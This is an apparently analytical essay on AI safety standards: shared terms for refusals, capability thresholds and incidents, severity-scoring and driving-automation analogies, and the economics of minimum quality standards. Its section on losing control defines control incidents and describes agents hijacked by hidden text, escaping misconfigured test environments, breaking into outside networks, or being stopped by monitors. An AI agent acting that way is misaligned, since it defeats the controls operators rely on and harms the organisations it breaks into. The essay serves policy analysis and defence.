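A cheaper study is possible in Europe. Providers of high-risk AI systems can already follow EN 18286, but their main legal duties begin only in December 2027. Researchers could inspect a sample of these providers in 2027, along with similar firms that sell only outside the EU, and inspect them all again a year or two after the duties begin. If the first group improved more, the difference would be an estimate of the combined effect of the standard and the law. The study could not separate the two, and it would underestimate their effect if some firms had prepared before the first inspection. Researchers would also have to start soon, because they could not measure the firms' earlier practices once the duties had begun.

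## What a shared vocabulary contributes

A standard could be worth having even if trials showed that it did not change how firms protect their AI systems, because it gives them common terms. If two developers mean the same thing by "incident", an insurer can compare their records even if neither has added a safeguard. Leading developers need common terms as much as weaker ones do, so this benefit doesn't depend on improving weaker firms' practices.

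### What people can do with common terms

Suppose a developer asks a model 100 dangerous questions. The model refuses 60 outright, answers 30 in part and answers 10 fully. The refusal rate is 90% if partial answers count as refusals and 60% if they don't. Two developers with equally cautious models could therefore publish very different figures. A common definition of refusal, applied to the same questions, would make their figures comparable, but it would not make either model safer.

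Common terms also let people combine incident reports. A firm whose agent once found a password in an old log file may treat it as bad luck, but 50 such reports under one heading would reveal a common fault. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing, a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority. Both work better if the people receiving the reports know what each sender counted as an incident.

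If a kind of incident has a shared definition, a hospital's contract can require its supplier to report every such incident, the supplier can accept the same clause from all its customers, and an auditor can check the supplier's records against that definition. At a panel recorded in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026), Amanda Craig of Microsoft said the company's internal AI standard gives its engineers and sales staff a shared idea of good practice, and she wanted the same for the wider market. Esther Tetruashvily of OpenAI wanted standards to translate her company's risk management into terms its customers use. Both companies want customers to trust the AI they sell, but a shared vocabulary would benefit those customers too.

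### How three leaders define their thresholds

Leading developers don't yet share a vocabulary for the abilities that worry them most. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with a published safety policy in 2025. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set capability thresholds (levels of ability that call for stronger precautions) but name and define them differently.

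Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses the term Critical Capability Level for an ability that could raise the risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. An alert threshold just below each critical level signals that a model may soon reach it. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google raises security to level 2+* that version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical. In its April 2025 edition, High means a large increase in an existing danger and Critical means a new kind of danger. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising this framework in August 2026. Anthropic changed its thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons before publishing its *Risk Report*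 (2026) the same month.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edition | Thresholds updated by August 2026 | April 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| Speeding up AI research | AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve | High: the model helps each researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would. Critical: it is a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Acceleration: AI progress is substantially faster than its historical rate. Automation: the model can replace any team working on AI capabilities at a similar cost |
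| Biological and chemical weapons | Includes a threshold for developing novel weapons | High: the model helps novices make known weapons. Critical: it helps experts make highly dangerous novel ones, or makes weapons without human help | Critical: the model helps actors with low to medium resources cause additional severe harm. Tracked: the harm is significant but not severe |

Suppose AI tools double the speed of a company's research compared with 2024. The company would probably cross Anthropic's threshold. It might have reached OpenAI's High level, but it would fall well short of the speed test for Critical, which requires a fivefold increase. Under Google DeepMind's definition, the result would depend on whether a doubling is "substantial", a term it does not quantify.

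The companies also use different evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that it had placed its Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity after evaluating it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic told investors it had met its AI research threshold. Anthropic based that decision on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Both of Anthropic's statements can be true, but a headline that two companies had "crossed a threshold" would equate a forecast with a test result.

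Even for cyberattacks, the thresholds measure different things. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if, with suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step guidance. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much a model adds to an attacker's ability to cause severe harm, compared with having no generative AI. A common vocabulary could let the companies keep different thresholds but require each to specify the baseline, the amount of help and the evidence, so that outsiders could convert one company's result into another's terms.

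### How company terms differ from those of standards bodies

The mismatch extends beyond thresholds to the definition of risk. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, October 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards on risk management. The frameworks mostly left "risk" undefined, and the standards define it inconsistently. ISO 31000, a general standard, defines risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can include good outcomes, while ISO 14971, for medical devices, defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

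The word "evaluation" also causes confusion. To an AI developer it usually means testing a model, such as by measuring how many hacking tasks it completes. In risk-management standards, that test is part of risk analysis. Risk evaluation comes afterwards, when the firm compares the estimated risk with its criteria and decides whether to accept it. A developer could truthfully tell an auditor that it had completed its evaluations without having decided whether the risk was acceptable.

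Ziosi and colleagues also found that the frameworks rarely connected a capability threshold to the likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation's criterion, by contrast, allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. No AI framework had a comparable figure, and it was unclear whether the same tier represented the same risk in different domains. The comparison used 2025 editions, some of which the companies have since replaced, but Google DeepMind's newer definitions still use phrases such as "severe scale" instead of a probability.

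The general standards did not explicitly cover reporting serious incidents and offered little on testing by outsiders, while some company frameworks included both. Telling developers to adopt only ISO's vocabulary would therefore leave some of their most useful practices without a name.

Researchers also have to choose among existing terms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses "mitigation" for measures that make harm less likely or less severe. ISO 31000 uses the broader term "treatment", which also covers transferring a risk to someone else or accepting it. A developer that buys insurance against a cyberattack has treated the risk in ISO's sense, but the attack is no less likely.

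One paper sorts unsolved problems into those where scientists disagree, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where firms fail to apply practices that everyone accepts. A shared vocabulary should help most with the second kind, because some of those conflicts come from using one word for two different steps. It can't settle a scientific disagreement about how to measure a model's dangerous abilities.

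### A definition of losing control

In October 2026 three US agencies, NIST, the NSA (signals intelligence) and CISA (cybersecurity), published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. The document followed that summer's breaches by agents under test, and it defines two kinds of event.

A control incident is an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit a task or keep humans in charge. The rules can be implicit, and an event can count even if it affects no outsider. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one.

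The crucial word is "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take the action. If an agent leaks data because a criminal hid an instruction in a web page, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it is not in itself a control incident. The same applies to a model that someone deliberately built to misbehave on a signal.

A control incident also differs from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system causes the trouble. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network on its own initiative. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment may cause a control incident without attacking any computer.

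Suppose two firms each have the same ten events in a year. In four, an agent used a badly configured test environment to reach an outside system. In three, hidden text hijacked an agent, and in the other three, a monitor stopped an agent that was about to leave its test. The first firm treats the four configuration cases as engineering faults and ignores the three attempts that were stopped, so it reports only the hijackings. The second reports all ten. An insurer comparing the reports would conclude that the second firm was more than three times as dangerous.

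Under the October definitions, both firms would report four control incidents and three near-misses, and would record the hijackings separately as security matters. The four configuration faults count because the guidance explicitly includes agents that exploit weaknesses created by human error. The insurer could then see that the two firms are equally safe, although the definitions would not have made either one safer.

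The definitions can still be disputed. Firms have to decide which actions are "significant" and what their implicit rules were, and the agencies left a common severity score for future work. A firm that cannot establish why an agent misbehaved may also prefer to blame an attacker. The guidance reduces this risk by asking firms to keep logs that let an investigator reconstruct what an agent did.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects that the definition excludes hijacked agents and that the guidance was not written for the organisations that agents break into. The executive counts about 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, but estimates that the total is above 80. Mitiga sells security services, and the larger figure is the executive's own. Even so, the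 gap between the two figures is a fair example of the problem a definition is meant to solve.

The exclusion is defensible because a firm prevents hijacking by screening what an agent reads, but prevents uninstructed actions by limiting and monitoring the agent itself. A database that mixed the two kinds of incident would make it harder to tell which measure was failing. But victims need help in either case, and a scheme that counted only one kind would serve them poorly.

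Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the definitions to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits even though the guidance is voluntary. The definitions may also clash with other official terms. For example, a control incident that injures nobody may fall outside California's narrower definition. The guidance also calls AI "super intelligence" because, according to ExecutiveGov, an executive order told agencies to use that term in official communications. The Future of Life Institute reserves "superintelligence" for AI far more able than people, so a reader could easily misjudge which systems the guidance covers.

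### Severity scores for software flaws

Computer security has had a common scale for two decades. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams maintains, rates a software flaw from 0 to 10. An assessor answers a fixed set of questions, and a formula turns the answers into a score. In version 3.1, for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, the score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and limited to 10:

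impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × V × X × P × U

C, I and A measure the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. V reflects how an attacker reaches the system, X how complex the attack is, P what access the attacker needs beforehand, and U whether another person has to do something, such as open a file.

Under version 3 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a flaw that lets an attacker without an account easily take over a system through the internet scores 9.8, or "critical", if nobody else has to act. If an assessor decides that a user must open a file, the score falls to 8.8, or "high". A 2019 directive gave US federal agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws in systems exposed to the internet and 30 days to fix high ones, so this one judgement could double the deadline.

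In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to rate common types of flaw and found that they disagreed about several of the questions. When 59 of them rated the same flaws again later, 68% changed their severity rating. Most participants knew about CVSS's problems and still found it useful.

*Can the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Be Trusted?* (Johnson et al., 2018) compared the scores in five leading vulnerability databases and found them fairly consistent, with a few exceptions. Staff who score flaws every day probably develop shared habits, and some databases may consult one another. This suggests that AI incident reports would be more comparable if a small trained team classified them than if each firm classified its own.

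Organisations also use the score as a measure of risk, which its designers didn't intend. It measures how severe a flaw could be, not how likely anyone is to attack it. *Time to Change the CVSS?* (Spring et al., 2021) criticises this use and argues that the formula itself lacks a proper justification. Even so, the payment card industry uses the score in its security standard, under which a scan of a shop's external systems generally fails if it finds a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. A shop owner who knows nothing about security can act on that result, which would be much harder if every scanning company had its own scale.

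### Levels of driving automation

SAE International, an engineering standards body, published its J3016 classification of driving automation in 2014. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. A Level 1 system helps with steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, but a person must take over when asked. A Level 4 car also drives itself only in certain conditions, but doesn't need a person to take over. A Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere a human driver could.

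The US road-safety regulator adopted SAE's levels of driving automation in 2016 in place of its own. In 2021 it used them in an order requiring companies to report crashes. By May 2022 companies had reported 392 crashes involving Level 2 systems and 130 involving higher levels. The regulator needed agreed terms to collect the two groups separately. But it warned against using the totals to rank manufacturers, because the reports did not include the distance driven and companies whose cars transmit crash data automatically knew about more of their crashes.

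Stayton and Stilgoe (2020), in *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles*, criticise the levels. They argue that a numbered scale suggests steady progress towards a car that needs no human help, and draws attention away from the people and surroundings that every system depends on. A slow shuttle on a single fixed route can be Level 4, while a car that assists its driver on almost any motorway is Level 2. The shuttle's higher number doesn't make it more advanced in every way, or safer. SAE had warned from the start that the levels were descriptive and did not imply the order in which systems would reach the market.

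Brand names may explain more of drivers' misunderstanding of automated driving systems than the SAE levels do. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published a survey of more than 2,000 drivers about several Level 2 systems, identified only by name. For Tesla's "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with a third or fewer for each of the others. The SAE level correctly indicated that all the systems required the driver's full attention, but this information did not reach the drivers who needed it.

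AI thresholds could mislead in a similar way. The companies have not shown that a model below "High" is harmless, or that "Critical" is equally bad for cyberattacks and for weapons, but a reader might assume either because the labels look like levels on a single scale.

### Whether early terms mislead

The deeper objection is that a committee may agree on terms before anyone understands the danger. Once laws, contracts and databases use those terms, people look for the harms that have names and overlook the others. ISO/IEC 22989 already needs an amendment because it predates the widespread use of generative AI. The October definitions could become outdated in the same way. They cover agents that depart from their instructions, so they would not cover a disaster in which thousands of agents did exactly what their operators asked. Capability thresholds mostly apply to one model at a time, and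 could fail to detect a danger that arises when several models work together.

Advocates can reply that definitions change. Google DeepMind published four editions of its framework in 23 months, according to Rijo. CVSS is in its fourth major version, and SAE has revised its levels several times. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST intends to update its general guidance on incidents, with one part on cybersecurity and perhaps another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The updated guidance might cover hijacked agents and harm from agents that followed instructions.

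Revising a standard has drawbacks, however. Version 3 of CVSS scored many flaws higher than version 2 did, so an apparent rise in severity could come from the change of scale. A law that copied the old wording also keeps it until legislators amend it. The companies can revise their own frameworks easily because nobody else has to agree, which is also why the frameworks differ so much.

Security databases partly solve this problem by publishing the assessor's answers beside each CVSS score. Anyone who distrusts the formula can apply another one to the same answers. AI incident reports could work the same way if they recorded what the agent did, what its operator had told it, what it had read and which systems it reached, as well as whether the firm called the event a control incident. Researchers could then reclassify old reports whenever the definition changed.

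A shared vocabulary can also come from outside a consensus standards process. An association of security teams wrote CVSS and three government agencies wrote the October definitions, both outside ISO's committees. SAE's levels first appeared in 2014 and became a joint publication with ISO only in 2021. That order fits the division of labour Roberts and Ziosi recommend.

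## What a minimum standard does to leaders, newcomers and later laws

Shared terms leave firms free to take as much or as little care as before. A minimum standard is meant to change the weakest firms' conduct, but others react to it too. Leaders may take more care or less, newcomers may stay out of the market, and legislators may decide that a law is no longer urgent.

### How a floor can push the best firm higher

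*Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) shows that a minimum quality standard can lead the best firms to raise their quality even though they would have met the standard anyway. In the model, firms pay a fixed cost that rises with quality, then compete on price. They undercut each other more when their products are more alike. The standard brings the weaker product closer to the better one, so the better firm improves its product to restore some of the difference.

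The two-firm model in Boccard and Wauthy (2004), *Regulating Quality by Regulating Quantity*, gives convenient formulas for the prices. If the leader's quality is L, its rival's quality is R, and r = R/L, then

leader's price = 2L(1 − r)/(4 − r) and rival's price = R(1 − r)/(4 − r).

Suppose there are 100 buyers. The keenest would pay $100 for a product of quality 100, and the amounts the others would pay are spread evenly down to zero. The leader sells quality 100. Its rival could match this at no cost but chooses 57, because selling identical products would start a price war. Now a regulator requires a quality of at least 80, and the leader can spend $630 to raise its own quality to 120.

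| | No floor | Floor of 80, leader stays at 100 | Floor of 80, leader moves to 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's quality | 57 | 80 | 80 |
| Leader's price | $25 | $12.50 | $24 |
| Rival's price | $7.14 | $5 | $8 |
| Leader's revenue | $1,458 | $781 | $1,440 |
| Rival's revenue | $208 | $156 | $240 |
| Buyers served | 88 | 94 | 90 |

Without a floor, moving to 120 would bring the leader only $567 in extra revenue, so it would not spend the $630. With the floor, the same improvement brings $659, so the leader makes it. It still ends up worse off than before, with $810 after paying for the improvement. The rival gains, and so do the buyers, who get better products at a lower price per unit of quality. Ronnen found the same pattern for buyers and noted that the case for a floor is stronger when good products also benefit third parties, as safety products do.

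### When the leader barely responds

Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, changed one assumption and reached the opposite conclusion about welfare. Firms in his model compete on quantity, meaning each decides how much to supply and prices then adjust until everything sells. A firm cannot win the whole market by undercutting, so competition is less intense and firms have less need to make their products different.

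*A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Napel and Oldehaver, 2009) models a minimum quality standard in a market with two firms. Without a standard, if the leader's quality is 100, the weaker firm's is about 36. With a minimum of 50, the weaker firm chooses exactly 50 and the leader rises to less than 101. The leader never raises its quality by more than about 5.5% of the weaker firm's increase. Both firms lose profit, and together they lose more than buyers gain. Buyers gain as a group, but those who care least about quality pay more per unit of quality or stop buying. If the minimum is above about 74, the weaker firm loses money and leaves the market.

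These sums exclude harm to anyone other than the buyers and sellers, so a safety floor could still be worthwhile. Napel and Oldehaver also found that a floor can make it harder for the two firms to collude on output, a benefit that may outweigh the losses.

The result also depends on the number of firms. *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition* (Pezzino, 2006) recounts a 1998 model by Carlo Scarpa in which three firms compete on price. A minimum standard makes the middle firm raise its quality, and the top firm, facing closer competition, lowers its own. In Pezzino's model, where three firms compete on quantity, the top firm raises its quality very slightly and the middle firm lowers its own. Total welfare falls if all three firms are domestic but may rise if some are foreign, since a country does not count foreign firms' lost profits. That could matter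 in Europe, which buys much of its AI from American companies.

### Whether buyers would reward a safer leader

AI fits the economic models' cost assumption fairly well, because testing an AI system costs about the same whether it has a thousand users or a million. It is less clear whether AI firms compete on price or quantity. They publish prices and undercut one another, but the computing capacity they have already bought limits how much they can sell. In either case, the leaders probably respond little to a minimum standard.

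A bigger difference is that buyers in these models can see quality, whereas AI customers can rarely see how careful a developer is. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, shows that when buyers cannot judge a product before they buy it, competition can eliminate the price premium that makes high quality worth producing. She suggests that industry associations that can set quality standards and punish offenders may be useful in such markets. McQuade, Salant and Winfree (2009), in *Markets with Untraceable Goods of Unknown Quality*, study goods such as fruit, where buyers also cannot identify the producer. Each firm's care improves a reputation it shares with its rivals, so every firm takes too little care, and a minimum standard improves welfare. AI buyers know whose model they are using, but an accident at one developer could still damage trust in the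 others.

These results strengthen the case for a minimum standard but weaken the case that it makes leaders raise their own standards. A leader can stand out through capability instead, which buyers can see. Ronnen's mechanism is most likely to work for faults that hurt the customer, such as leaked data or an agent that strangers can hijack, especially if independent tests make those faults visible. It is least likely to work for precautions against disasters, because most of the people they protect are not customers.

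### Rules for deployers alone

A minimum standard might even lead a developer to do less on safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts its model for a particular use. The developer first brings the product to some level of safety, the specialist may then add more, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either firm or both, with strict penalties.

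Here is a simple example of how a minimum standard can go wrong. Suppose two firms contribute to a product, and each earns $1 million for every unit of safety the product has. Adding x units costs a firm $x² million. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.5 units, so the product's safety is 1.0 and each firm makes $0.75 million.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to ensure that the product's safety is at least 0.9. The developer no longer needs to contribute to safety, because the specialist has to reach 0.9 by itself or give up the product. The developer's profit rises to $0.9 million. The specialist's falls to $0.09 million, which is still more than it would earn by leaving the market. The product's safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

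A strict enough floor avoids this. If the specialist has to reach 1.2, the product will be safer than without regulation. The best outcome in the example comes from binding both firms. If the developer must provide 0.6 and the finished product must reach 1.2, each firm adds 0.6 and makes $0.84 million, more than it made without rules. Neither firm would have added that much on its own, because it would have paid the whole cost of the extra safety and received only half the revenue. Laufer and colleagues call such rules a commitment mechanism.

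Standards that bind deployers but not the leading developers may lead those developers to invest less in safety. This risk applies mainly to standards with legal force, because a developer cannot count on its customers to meet a voluntary one. It also arises only if the developer was investing in safety because buyers paid for it.

### When the minimum becomes a target or a defence

In Napel and Oldehaver's model, the weaker firm does exactly what the standard requires, which is more than it would otherwise have done. But a certificate makes a firm that barely passed look the same as one that far exceeded the requirement, so a firm that would have done more than required may lose the reward for its extra effort.

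A firm can treat a minimum standard as sufficient, as happened with the Titanic's lifeboats. When the ship sank in 1912, it had lifeboat places for about 1,180 of the roughly 2,200 people on board, which was more than British rules required. The rules set the number of boats by tonnage, but their top category began at 10,000 tons, and the Titanic was over 46,000 tons. The rules were weakest for the largest ships, much as a standard based on settled practice would be weakest for the most capable AI models.

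Compliance can also help a firm in court, but how much varies. In 2000 the US Supreme Court barred a claim against Honda by a driver whose 1987 car had no airbag. Federal rules had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and the court ruled five to four that the lawsuit would undermine that choice. In 2011 it allowed a similar claim against Mazda over a seat belt, because giving carmakers a choice was not a significant aim of that rule. Courts have also demanded more than an industry's usual practice. In 1932 an appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though tug owners did not generally fit them.

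Legislators can strengthen the defence. Since 2018 an Ohio law has protected businesses from some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programmes reasonably conform to a recognised framework, such as NIST's or the ISO/IEC 27000 standards. This gives a careless firm a reason to adopt a framework, which is what advocates of a floor want, but it also protects a firm whose customers needed more than the framework required. That trade-off may be worthwhile for an AI deployer following well-tested practices, but it would be much more dangerous for a leading developer, because there is no settled practice yet for controlling its most capable agents.

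### Whether the cost keeps newcomers out

If meeting a standard costs every firm $200,000 a year, a start-up with $2 million in revenue spends 10% of it on compliance, while a company with $1 billion spends 0.02%. If the start-up cannot pay, the standard protects the larger company from a competitor.

Boccard and Wauthy argue that this is the main weakness of minimum quality standards. In the earlier example, the weaker firm earned $208 without a floor and $156 with a floor of 80 if the leader did not improve its product. If entering the market costs $180, the firm enters without the floor and stays out with it, leaving the leader with a monopoly. The higher the cost of entry, the lower the floor has to be to let a newcomer in. Boccard and Wauthy prefer to limit how much the incumbent can sell, which gives the newcomer a protected market share and a reason to choose high quality. They also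 describe other models in which floors weaken the incentive to innovate, or firms steer the regulator towards a standard that leaves the whole industry worse off.

Some empirical evidence supports the theoretical worry. The economists Joseph Hotz and Mo Xiao found that state regulation of American child care reduced the number of centres, especially in poorer areas, and raised quality, especially in richer ones.

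Large firms may welcome strict rules. Lambertini and Scarpa (1999), in *Minimum Quality Standards and Predatory Behaviour*, show that a minimum quality standard can enable a firm to drive out its rival. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019) sets out conditions under which firms use the scientific information they give regulators to get stricter domestic health and safety standards on their own products. A leader's support for a strict standard is therefore weak evidence of its motives.

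Critics made this charge repeatedly in 2026. AI Central argued that if the White House Accord became law, competitors would bear the full cost of controls that its six signatories already had. The accord itself says that the measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations". According to AI Central, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has described the companies' safety campaign as a "moat" against competitors. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI drew similar complaints.

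Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that governments should not let the companies "form a safety cartel", though he thinks many of their safety concerns are genuine. The two views are compatible because a rule can reduce a real danger and still keep out competitors.

The complaint about secrecy is easier to check. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary framework for government reviews of powerful models before release, and officials finished it by 1 August. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House showed it to selected technology companies but generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it. A newcomer cannot prepare for a review without seeing the criteria.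 Consensus standards are better in this respect because anyone can buy the text.

One reply from advocates on cost is that rules can vary with a firm's size, as they do under the thresholds in US laws on frontier AI, or with what its model can do. A firm that uses a hosted chatbot could follow a short list of controls, while any developer whose model has advanced hacking ability would have to test it, whatever the developer's size.

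The other reply is that firms without a common standard face separate demands from each customer. Mueller and Yoo argue that shared criteria reduce uncertainty and the cost of dealing with other parties. Suppose a supplier can spend either 30 hours a year on each customer's safety questionnaire or 240 hours a year on a certificate that every customer accepts. With 20 customers, the certificate saves 360 hours a year. With 3, it takes 150 hours more than the questionnaires. The two take the same time with 8 customers.

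A standard can therefore help a growing supplier while discouraging a new one. The saving also disappears if customers want both the certificate and their own questionnaires. Large buyers could prevent that by agreeing to accept the certificate instead, and governments could subsidise a small firm's first certificate.

### Whether voluntary rules delay laws or prepare them

A voluntary standard may make a law seem unnecessary. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials, all groups that demand environmental regulation. When firms adopted fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes, all three groups became less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

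In a 2019 article for Stanford's business school, Malhotra explains that firms might do this on purpose, because going further than the law requires can signal to citizens, activists and politicians that they are dealing with the problem and that costly regulation is unnecessary. But the experiments measured what people wanted, not which laws legislatures passed. They also concerned the environment, where most people already have opinions, while AI safety is less familiar.

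Other research points in the opposite direction. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, ran two studies of practices such as selling cage-free eggs. They considered whether a company's announcement would lead the public to think that companies had the matter under control or that it needed regulation. Their results suggest that an announcement can increase support for a law. Both sets of findings may be right, since a voluntary change could alert people who had never thought about an issue and reassure those who were already demanding action. In the theoretical model of firms, activists and regulators in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays.

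Industry standards have sometimes taken the place of laws and sometimes led to them. After US senators held hearings on violent video games in 1993 and proposed a federal rating system, the industry created its own ratings board in 1994, and Congress never passed the bill. *Industry AI "Standards" May Be a Good Band-Aid* (Gupta, 2024) describes how social media companies set up ways for users to complain before most countries required them, and how India in 2021 and the EU in 2024 then made such systems compulsory. In AI, developers voluntarily began publishing model cards, short documents describing how they trained and tested a model, and the EU's AI Act now encourages developers of free and open-source tools to adopt similar practices. But Gupta points out that companies choose what to disclose in their cards, and that Meta disclosed less about the training data for Llama 2 than for the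 original model. He concludes that industry practice is a useful source for enforceable standards but a poor replacement for them.

American AI policy in 2025 and 2026 may show both effects. California's SB 53 turned the leading developers' voluntary practice of publishing safety frameworks into a legal duty. But the White House may have delayed federal rules by leaving the leaders to agree on standards first, though nobody can know whether they would otherwise have come sooner.

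Even a small delay can cancel the benefit of a modest standard. Suppose a law would prevent 100 harms a year, a voluntary standard would prevent 10, and the law has a 50% chance of passing if there is no standard. The expected benefit without the standard is 50 harms prevented. If the standard lowers the law's chance to q, the expected benefit is

100q + 10(1 − q),

which falls below 50 once q is less than about 44%. Losing six percentage points would therefore be enough to make the standard harmful. If the standard also gave legislators a better text, so that the law prevented 110 harms, q could fall to 40% before the standard did net harm.

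These figures are invented, and they apply only where a law is a real prospect. Most practices of small deployers face no such prospect, so a standard for them has little legislation to displace. An agreement among the leading developers is riskier, because legislators are considering laws for those companies. It is also closer to the case in which Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect, where the whole industry had joined.
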